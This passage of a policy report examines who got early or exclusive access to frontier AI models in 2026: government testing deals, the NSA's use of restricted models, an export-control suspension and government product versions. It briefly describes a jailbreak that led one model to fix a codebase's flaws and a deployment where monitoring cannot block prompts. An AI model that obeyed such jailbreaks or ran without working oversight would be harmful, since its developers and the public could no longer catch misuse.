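If OpenAI began training the mathematics model on 28 August, its staff had used it for less than three months when Mills's article appeared, so they did not yet have a year's head start. The public could still need a year to catch up.

Scoring an unreleased model on a common scale would narrow the range of possible leads. At 14 ECI points a year, a one-month lead over public models would be about one point, and a one-year lead would be 14. The ECI estimate for Claude Mythos Preview had a 90% interval eight points wide, equal to about seven months of progress. With that much uncertainty, one round of testing could usually distinguish a one-month lead from a one-year lead, but not from a three-month lead. The developer would also have to disclose when staff first used the tested version.

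For mathematics, testers could give the withheld model and several public ones the same unsolved problems, with the same prompts and computing budget. The problems would have to be new, because developers can now train on OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. Suppose the withheld model solved 9% of the new problems, the best public model 7%, and the best public model of a year earlier 1%. The withheld model would then look a few months ahead at most.

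If the withheld model scored 9% and both public models scored 1%, the result would be harder to interpret. The withheld model might be a year or more ahead. But Pachocki describes major results arriving suddenly after a single upgrade, so a public model that solves almost nothing might be just short of that level and catch up with its next version. Testers could measure the lead only after it ended, by repeating the comparison with each new public model until one matched the withheld model.

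## Governments that get models first or decide who else does

Government-first access means that a government uses or tests a model before its public release. Developers sometimes give government testers a model early, so the testers can compare it with public ones and officials can learn what is coming. Officials with early use of a model can also apply it, for instance to search a rival state's networks for weaknesses. A government can also decide which companies and agencies get the model next, even if it doesn't run the model itself. Choosing the users comes closest to creating exclusive access, because the government can leave opponents off the list.

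### Testing agreements

The US government has had agreements to test unreleased models since 2024. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute, part of the Commerce Department, is now called CAISI. In May 2026 the department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

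Developers may also give CAISI versions without safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. Doolpa (2026) claims this about the new agreements but cites only unnamed reporting, which is weak evidence. The claim became more plausible in September, when the US government was among the testers with full access to GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity capabilities.

The agreements gave officials no veto. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, officials were not blocking releases, though their reviews could affect the timing. The public may not learn much from the tests. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) concerns reports that CAISI had instructions to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If those reports are right, some of the people best placed to measure a private lead can't tell the public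 how large it is.

### The executive order of June 2026

In May, spy agencies and the Commerce Department were at odds over who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026). President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, gave a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and cybersecurity. The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework in which a developer could:

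- ask whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities exceed a threshold set through classified tests;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to select the trusted partners who get early access.

The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting several other officials. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objecting that this designation isn't voluntary. A developer can withhold a model but can't refuse the "covered" label or contest a classified test. His objection applies mainly to models already on sale, because the NSA can hardly test an unreleased model without its developer's help.

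News reports differ on what kind of release follows the 30 days. According to an Associated Press story published by AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), the government vets models for up to 30 days before their public release. According to a Reuters story published by The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, the period ends with release to trusted partners. Reuters is right, because the order refers to release "to other trusted partners" and sets no date for public release.

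The public can therefore wait longer than 30 days, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* also points out. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. If the government took its full 30 days and the partners then had the model for 13 days, as they did with GPT-5.6, the public would get it 43 days after the government. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a rejected draft from May allowed the government 90 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14.

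At the recent rate, 30 days of progress is about 1.2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The actual gap depends on the model, and a new one can score several points higher than anything on sale. The order doesn't restrict the government to testing during the 30 days. It subjects access to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security and use, and leaves the details to the framework.

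The order also protects developers less than some accounts suggest. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) describes it as prohibiting a mandatory licensing or approval process, but the order states only that nothing in its section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" one. Officials can't base a licensing system on that section, but they keep whatever powers other laws give them. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

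### The NSA's early use of models

Some agencies were already using restricted models before the order. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported on 28 April that the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing institute had Claude Mythos Preview. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, did not, so the NSA had a lead over another federal agency as well as over the public.

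The NSA had Mythos Preview at least 42 days before the public got Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's safeguards prolonged the NSA's lead in hacking, but according to Anthropic, the open-weight GLM-5.3 had ended that lead by 21 August, nearly four months after the Axios report.

By August the NSA was also using versions of Mythos experimentally, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Defense One. Current and former officials told the Times that the agency was testing the defences of US military networks and evaluating how well the technology could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A government could use an early model in these ways to gain an advantage over another state, though the reporting doesn't include how many useful flaws the agency found.

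On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an audience in Bethesda, Maryland, "We want access to all the models." He didn't say which models the agency used or whether any developer had given it an unreleased one. "Access" could mean sending requests to a company's service, running a copy inside a government system, or getting a model for security tests of classified networks. Only a copy on the government's own computers would greatly reduce its dependence on the developer.

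A separate national security directive from June requires defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay, and encourages them to use several suppliers. The Defense Department had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on some military uses, although exceptions let the NSA keep working with Anthropic.

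### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched both models on 9 June. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, it received a government directive to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying. The directive's wording excluded even an allied government's testers, although the UK AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

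Kahn (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued the directive under its export-control powers. Those powers normally cover transfers of sensitive technology. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), applying them to the mere use of an AI model was unprecedented and raised doubts about the government's legal authority.

Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the government was worried about a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said a demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, also rejected the official case, telling reporters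 that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action had a factual basis.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 was the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, but customers still couldn't use it around the end of June, according to *The Once and Future Fable 5*. Restoring only Mythos 5 makes some sense if officials mainly feared that the public would jailbreak the model, since Anthropic had vetted the users of Mythos 5.

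The directive didn't bar Anthropic's American employees from using the models. If they kept their access, they had Mythos 5 for 14 days when no outside partner did, and Fable 5 for at least 18 days when the public didn't. Approved partners regained a lead over the public on 26 June. Their lead in hacking had no fixed end, because Fable 5 would still have its safeguards when it returned.

The order created only a small lead in general capability, though, because the public could still buy OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which was about three weeks of progress behind Fable 5. The order would have mattered far more if Anthropic had been well ahead of everyone else, or if the government had stopped both companies at once.

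The government also interrupted its own access. Defense One reports that parts of the NSA temporarily lost Mythos 5 because of the dispute. The officials who control a model may work in a different department from those who use it, so a government that can withhold a model from the public won't necessarily give its own hackers a lead.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned. At the government's request, it launched a limited preview instead. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the recipients as a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The public now had access to neither GPT-5.6 nor Fable 5.

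Journalists described a stronger government role than OpenAI's wording about sharing customers' names suggests. The Associated Press wrote that about 20 customers had been approved, and The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government approved access customer by customer. These reports are consistent with OpenAI's wording, because a company can share names in order to get approval.

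CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, according to Quartz (2026). The Commerce Department did the testing because the NSA-led process from the June order wasn't ready yet. The order gives Commerce only a consulting role. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day.

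The approved customers therefore had a 13-day lead over the public. If OpenAI would really have gone ahead with an open launch on 26 June, the government caused the whole delay. OpenAI's staff had a longer lead, because they had the model before the preview began. The agreements and delays of June and July affected different groups in different ways:

| Group ahead | Group behind | Model | Dates in 2026 | Lead |
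|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's American staff, if they kept access | Outside partners | Mythos 5 | 12 to 26 June | 14 days |
| Anthropic's American staff, if they kept access | The public | Fable 5 | From 12 June | At least 18 days |
| Approved defenders and infrastructure providers | The public | Mythos 5, for hacking | From 26 June | No fixed end |
| About 20 approved customers | The public | GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July | 13 days |
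| OpenAI's staff | The public | GPT-5.6 | Until 9 July | More than 13 days |

The lead in cybersecurity was real but limited. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the series, was competitive with Mythos Preview on the ExploitBench test while using about a third as many output tokens. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working exploit on its own. The public version, released on 9 July, refused most advanced hacking requests.

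Ordinary civil servants didn't necessarily get the GPT-5.6 models as early as the approved customers did. CAISI could examine the model and officials could hold back its release, but OpenAI's authorised service for federal agencies got the models only in August, after the public.

### Who picks the partners

Constantin relays a 17 July CNBC report, which cites two people familiar with the matter, that the Trump administration was dictating which organisations could use frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Under a government programme called Gold Eagle, Anthropic reportedly needed official approval for its Project Glasswing partners, and OpenAI for its Daybreak partners. The companies had previously chosen these partners themselves.

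The White House replied that participation was "voluntary", but officials might still be able to reject a partner once a developer has agreed to take part. The June order provides for developers and the government to choose partners together, and three weeks later both companies limited their models to groups that officials had accepted. CNBC's account is therefore believable for the most restricted models. It is less likely to apply to all of Daybreak, which had thousands of participants by November, including individuals.

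Supporters of early government access can argue that it gives defenders time. Reuters reports that officials want to find threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before companies deploy models widely. The June order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organisations have little chance of finding and repairing flaws in their own systems before attackers get similar tools. A clearinghouse set up under the order is supposed to check newly found flaws and coordinate repairs.

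Whether a delay helps depends on who has the model in the meantime. OpenAI didn't name its 20 customers, so outsiders can't tell whether they were responsible for important software or could repair any of it in 13 days. Defenders who weren't among the 20 had 13 fewer days to use the model. OpenAI objected for this reason, writing that such a process keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners, and should not become the long-term default.

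Much of the dispute is about who chooses the users rather than about testing. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he disliked the government "picking the customers". Anthropic went further, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a transparent and fair process. Both companies would accept a good deal of government testing, but they object to officials deciding who gets access without clear rules.

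Critics outside the industry worry more about political abuse. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that export controls on one company made it hard for others to refuse a "voluntary" request. It gives a hypothetical in which the administration shares a new model with the Republican National Committee before an election but withholds it from the Democratic National Committee. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that officials were deciding "company by company" with no law or oversight. The Brennan Center (2026), a civil-liberties group, called the ban on foreign users of Fable 5 chaotic and warned that it might preview later regulation.

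A 13-day lead with GPT-5.6 would probably not have decided an election. The institute's example becomes more serious if a model is far ahead of its rivals or if the partners keep it to themselves for months, and the order allows for both. Secrecy adds to the danger because an excluded party can't challenge the list if it doesn't know who is on it.

The White House had no plans to publish the framework when companies came to Washington on 4 August to review it, Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Two days later, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) listed what the public still didn't know, including which models the framework covered, its thresholds and the names of the trusted partners. Officials have a reason to keep the hacking tests classified, because a published test could guide attackers or let developers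 train for it, but that reason is much weaker for the rules on choosing partners.

A secret framework also favours the large companies that have read it over smaller competitors. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published. The testing programme does not cover open-weight models. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

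Progress by open-weight developers limits how long the US government can preserve anyone's lead. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 a week after GPT-5.6 reached the public, and its general capability was 4.4 months behind the best closed models. If the government holds back an American model for 30 days, it can keep its chosen users ahead of nearly everyone. If it holds the model back for half a year, open-weight developers may well catch up before the release, at least if they improve as quickly as they did in 2026.

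### Changes since October 2026

The administration has since added promises about safety without changing the June order's rules on early access. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that commits them to internal controls, audits and evaluations by third parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027.

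Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company will form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These steps could reveal more about how companies use unreleased models, but they don't determine which customers can get access to them.

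OpenAI has also given private evaluators closer access to its laboratories. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will get selected models, including some that the public can't use. METR, Transluce and Goodfire will do other work inside the company. Depending on the assessment, evaluators can use some of the same resources as the company's researchers, including source code and training data. OpenAI says the agreements deepen years of work with outside evaluators.

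Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November. From January, their committee chairs will be able to investigate the administration's decisions and demand documents. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was reworking her FRONTIER Act to require more reporting of safety incidents and new disclosures about AI systems that build their successors. The bill still has to pass Congress, and Trump could veto it.

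The testing framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress's criticism of the framework, considers it an open question whether the framework stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, even a close US ally might have to wait until the US government and its chosen partners have finished with a model.

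## Classified, national and regional versions: ahead of the public or behind

US officials gained their lead over the public in 2026 by testing models early and influencing who got them next. Most government employees instead use a commercial product that a developer has adapted for official work. The government products that developers have described differ from public ones mostly in what they refuse and where they run, rather than in capability. Some reached government users after the public already had the same model.

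### Claude Gov

Anthropic built Claude Gov for US national security agencies, and outsiders know more about it than about any comparable model. The Pentagon began using it in March 2025, about three months before Anthropic announced it in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). It can run in top secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025).

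Anthropic said its Claude Gov models refuse less often when they handle classified material, understand intelligence and defence documents better, know more of the languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better. It did not claim that they reason better than the public Claude. An intelligence analyst may therefore get much more useful work out of Claude Gov even if its general capability is no higher.

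A lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon has since clarified how the safeguards differ. The commercial Claude has three layers of protection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic trains the model to follow human intentions, runs systems that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and makes users agree to a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the monitoring system records a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

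The Pentagon's usage policy was looser too. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce either prohibition.

In 2025, by contrast, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. An agency that buys the ordinary product can therefore get less out of it than its experts need, even when the model is capable of the work.

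Claude Gov also gives its users unusual independence. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told a federal appeals court that it has no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon has deployed, and that the Pentagon can test them before deployment. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, by contrast, could lose access to Mythos 5 overnight. For a state that might use AI against an opponent or its own citizens, a model that no outsider can monitor or turn off could be worth more than a slightly better one.

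### Products from OpenAI and Google

When it launched OpenAI for Government in June 2025, OpenAI (2025) promised its most capable models in secure environments, custom models for national security "on a limited basis", and insight into what was coming next. The announcement did not describe the custom models, so they could be more capable than the public ones or only more permissive. The promised insight gives an agency a lead in information, which helps it plan but doesn't let it do anything new until the model arrives.

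ChatGPT Gov, introduced in January 2025, differs from public ChatGPT mainly in where it is hosted. Each agency installs and manages the user interface in its own Microsoft Azure cloud. In *Introducing ChatGPT Gov*, OpenAI describes it as another way for agencies to access its frontier models.

In September 2026 OpenAI gave governments a more substantial advantage by promising to approve every verified government entity for Daybreak Blue, its cybersecurity tier with fewer restrictions (OpenAI, *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). Government defenders can thus use GPT-6 Astra for work that the public version almost always refuses. This lead has no fixed end, but it isn't exclusive to government, because private defenders can join the same tier.

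The broader agreement covers federal, state, local and tribal governments, which together employ about 23 million people. A capability available to that many people would be hard to keep secret.

Google launched Gemini for Government Services on 20 October 2026, but only as a preview. MeriTalk (2026) lists Missouri's state government and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) among the early users. FedScoop's *Google launches Gemini for government services as new ‘agentic solution’* describes specialised skills for government staff and connections to the systems they use, built on the ordinary Gemini platform. According to MeriTalk, prompts and outputs stay within the agency's part of the cloud, and managers get audit logs. The product therefore differs from ordinary Gemini in its tools, data and hosting, but nothing in either account suggests a stronger underlying model.

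### The Pentagon's struggle to keep up

The military's planning documents are good evidence that government systems often lag behind public ones. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, directed its AI office to arrange for the latest models "within 30 days of public release". Meeting that deadline was to be a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. The department also complained of working with models that were "months or years old". It would have little need for a 30-day target if it already had secret access to much better models throughout its ranks.

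Users of classified systems used to wait far longer. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top secret cloud, which has no connection to the internet. Some of that work may have begun before GPT-4's public release in March 2023, so these users may have waited less than 18 months, but they still got GPT-4 well after the public did.

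The Pentagon's main AI platform, GenAI.mil, is meant to serve about three million military and civilian staff at all levels of classification. More than 1.6 million had used it within its first six months, according to the Department of War. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes a plan to put commercial models such as xAI's Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. In that plan, "classified" refers to the network and its data, and the model could be the same one that civilians use.

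The January memorandum also mentions special initiatives in a classified annex. The memorandum's 30-day target therefore applies to models for ordinary military users and does not show whether a small unit has better ones.

### Why an authorised service can be late

Parts of the same government got access to GPT-5.6 weeks apart. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, evaluated the model before its public release on 9 July 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* reported on 4 August that federal agencies already had access through ChatGPT Enterprise. An OpenAI spokesperson told the outlet that federal customers had been able to use the models since the day after the public release. A source familiar with the matter said that HHS made them available to its staff in late July, about two to three weeks after the public release.

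CAISI got access first, followed by about 20 approved customers, the public, federal customers, and finally the staff of one large department. Some government employees had access several weeks before the public, and others several weeks after.

The one-day delay and the longer wait at HHS are both consistent with how the government approves cloud services. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews a service's security once so that agencies can reuse the evidence. Each agency still decides under its own rules whether to allow the service and how to provide it to staff. HHS may have needed the extra weeks for those decisions, though a department can also be slow for reasons unrelated to security.

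FedRAMP certifies a whole cloud service, so an approved supplier can add a new model without starting certification again. Its newer process, 20x, relies more on automated checks of security evidence. OpenAI (2026) announced its authorisation under 20x on 27 April and said the service already included GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 Pro, the strongest version, had gone on sale four days earlier.

New features take longer because they can change how government data moves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* lists the latest models but far fewer features than the commercial product, with some additions still due in autumn 2026. Before those additions, federal users of ChatGPT on the web had only its chat mode, and its Work mode was "coming soon". Web search used stored pages instead of the live internet. The desktop app was in limited rollout, and programmers could use the coding tool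 Codex only through one specific version of its command-line program.

A civil servant and a private customer might have equally capable models on the same day, but the customer could give the model a long task with live web access while the civil servant could only chat with it. The civil servant would then be behind on work that depends on tools, and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would not show this difference.

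OpenAI's authorisation is at FedRAMP's Moderate level, which covers controlled but unclassified information, so the release dates of that service are not evidence about intelligence agencies or classified networks. The NSA had Claude Mythos Preview by late April 2026, when the public had no version of it. Someone who saw only the authorised services would have concluded that the government was slightly behind the public.

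### The Pentagon without Anthropic

A dispute with a supplier can also leave a government body behind the public. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk.

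Conflicting decisions from two courts in March and April left Anthropic barred from Defense Department contracts but able to keep working with other agencies, according to MeriTalk. In August a California district judge found that the wider ban was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's separate designation, which was made under another law. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (Mondaq, 2026) gives 30 September as the Pentagon's deadline for ending all work with the company. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

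Civilian agencies could still buy Claude during the dispute. A government-wide discount deal was running in September, though it was due to expire and officials had announced no renewal, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. The deal's existence does not show how many agencies used it.

The Pentagon's loss was also slower and less complete than the February order suggests. The government kept using Claude Gov after the designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and the NSA had exceptions. The Pentagon lost little general capability because Anthropic's competitors sold models that were nearly as good.

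Replacing Claude in existing systems may be harder than finding a model with the same score. Anthropic had said its models were part of mission workflows on classified networks through the defence contractor Palantir, and a new model would have to be connected, tested and approved for that work. At a meeting three days before the ban, Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the Pentagon had many other vendors.

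### Sovereign offerings

Other states have less leverage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the most advanced models and the largest computing facilities are concentrated in a few countries, while more governments are pursuing national AI strategies. A state that can't build a frontier model may seek a sovereign offering, which is a model service set up for that state, usually on infrastructure under its jurisdiction or control. OpenAI forms partnerships of this kind through its OpenAI for Countries programme.

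A domestic data centre protects a state's data from some foreign demands, but doesn't by itself give the state control of the model. The developer may keep the weights, choose the version and decide when to replace it. OpenAI's American government products give customers limited control. An agency that runs ChatGPT Gov in its own cloud controls the application its staff see. The FedRAMP service doesn't offer older models, so an agency that has tested one version can't simply keep using it.

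At the other extreme, a state could have a working copy that the developer can't reach, as the Pentagon does with Claude Gov. The state could test each version and refuse any update, but it would still need the developer to supply new versions. If the updates stopped, the copy would fall further behind the frontier every month.

The Washington appeals court treated this remaining dependence as a security risk even for the United States. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the court still found a risk because the company trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates. Foreign governments have more reason to worry because the US government can also cut off their access, as it did for foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

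A state that uses an open-weight model can keep a copy indefinitely and decide for itself when to change it, so nobody else can withdraw the model. Estimates from 2026 suggest that the model would usually be some months behind the best closed ones. A government choosing a sovereign offering must therefore often decide whether a newer model is worth the risk that somebody else will withdraw it.

### Delays in the EU and the UK

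Ordinary users outside the United States sometimes wait for models that Americans already have. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), is the most systematic study of this. It covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. For each release, the researchers compared availability in the EU and the UK with that in the United States, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

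Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. These percentages equal about 41 and 26 releases, which suggests the study's total of 68 cases counts the two markets separately. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

These percentages don't give a typical delay in days, because some models never arrived and averaging only the rest would make the waits look too short. The most important question about exclusive access is whether Europeans had to wait for the best available model, measured here by the top rank on the ECI. The UK never did, and the EU did once, when Anthropic's web app for Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late. Even then, European developers could use the model through Anthropic's API on the same day as Americans.

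GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as shortages of computing power, missing language support or products that were not ready. The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially as applied to training on personal data. Images, audio and live video seem to have faced more obstacles than text. For example, OpenAI's video generator Sora had launched elsewhere but was still unavailable in the EU and the UK in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

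The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, so the text of those laws can't explain the difference between the two. GovAI tentatively attributes it to the EU's stricter enforcement and slower clarification of how the rules apply to language models. This may overstate the role of regulation, because a company that wants looser rules has a reason to blame existing ones for a delay that would have happened anyway.

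The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays. This finding is limited because the Act's provisions on general-purpose models applied only from August 2025 and could not be enforced until August 2026, after the data end. Co-author John Lidiard told Markeviciute (2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*) that policymakers should consider delayed access when designing AI rules.

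Delays became rarer over time, and there were none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. But that count leaves out models that were not released to the public anywhere, such as Mythos Preview, and by then these mattered more. GovAI suggests that US national security policy may now be a bigger barrier to European access than Europe's own regulation. Some foreign organisations still have access, since Anthropic has extended Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. A few foreign companies may therefore have a better model for cyber defence than most Americans do.

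### Who is ahead of the American public

| Group and version | Main difference from the public version | Position relative to the American public |
|---|---|---|
| NSA with Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A model the public could not use | Ahead |
| National security agencies with Claude Gov | Refusals, specialised training, usage terms, hosting | Ahead on classified work; general capability unknown |
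| Agencies with OpenAI's custom national security models | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| Government defenders with Daybreak Blue | Fewer cybersecurity refusals | Ahead in hacking, roughly level otherwise |
| Agencies with Gemini for Government Services | Tools, data connections, hosting | Probably level in capability |
| Federal customers with GPT-5.6 | Hosting, fewer features | One day behind on the model, further behind on features |
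| HHS staff with GPT-5.6 | As above | About two to three weeks behind |
| Ordinary Pentagon users, under the January 2026 target | Hosting and security approval | Up to 30 days behind if suppliers meet it |
| Pentagon without Claude | One major supplier fewer | Behind on Claude, close to level through other suppliers |
| Users of Microsoft's top secret cloud with GPT-4 | Hosting | Behind, by up to 18 months |
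| UK public | Usually none | Level on top-ranked models; 7% of all releases late or missing |
| EU public | Usually none | Level on top-ranked models except for one 71-day wait; 11% of all releases late or missing |

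## How the gap can grow while the delay stays the same

A developer could release every model four months after its staff start using it and still get further ahead of the public each year. If its internal models kept speeding up its research, each four-month delay would contain more progress than the one before. An outsider who compared only the dates of internal use and public release would not see the gap growing.

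A progress multiplier is how many months of ordinary AI progress a developer makes in one calendar month. "Ordinary" means the pace before AI did much of the research. Suppose the public always has what the developer's staff had $d$ months earlier, and let $m(s)$ be the multiplier at time $s$. The capability gap at time $t$, in months of ordinary progress, is the multiplier summed over the delay:

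$$G(t)=\int_{t-d}^{t} m(s)\,ds.$$

If the multiplier is constant, the gap is the multiplier times the delay. With a four-month delay, a multiplier of 1 gives a gap of 4 months and a multiplier of 3 gives 12. Now suppose the multiplier is 1 at month 0 and doubles every four months, so $m(s)=2^{s/4}$. From month 4 onwards, the gap is

$$G(t)=\int_{t-4}^{t}2^{s/4}\,ds=\frac{4}{\ln 2}\left(2^{t/4}-2^{(t-4)/4}\right)\approx 2.89\times 2^{t/4}.$$

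The last column below converts the gap into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at the recent rate of 14 points a year:

| Month | Multiplier | Gap in months of ordinary progress | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 4 | 11.5 | 13.5 |
| 12 | 8 | 23.1 | 26.9 |

These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The public is four months behind in every row because it gets the same accelerating series of models four months late. But a rival that matched the public models at month 12 and had to build its own at the ordinary pace would need 23 months to reach the level the developer had at month 12.

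The gap grows only while the multiplier is rising. If the multiplier rises to 3 and stays there, the gap triples and then stops growing. The formula also assumes that the developer keeps improving its models during the delay. If the developer finishes one strong model and builds nothing better for four months, its lead doesn't grow in that time.

The argument works only if internal models raise research output, a shortage of computing power does not cancel the gain, the developer keeps its newest models for its own use, and rivals do not speed up equally.

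### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The best evidence on the size of a real multiplier is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to training data records, figures on computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It considered this estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3.

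METR based this partly on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At that rate, a four-month delay equals 7.6 months of progress at the earlier pace. METR's wider range gives 5.2 to 12 months. The real acceleration is well below that in the doubling example, where the multiplier would average 3.4 over the first year.

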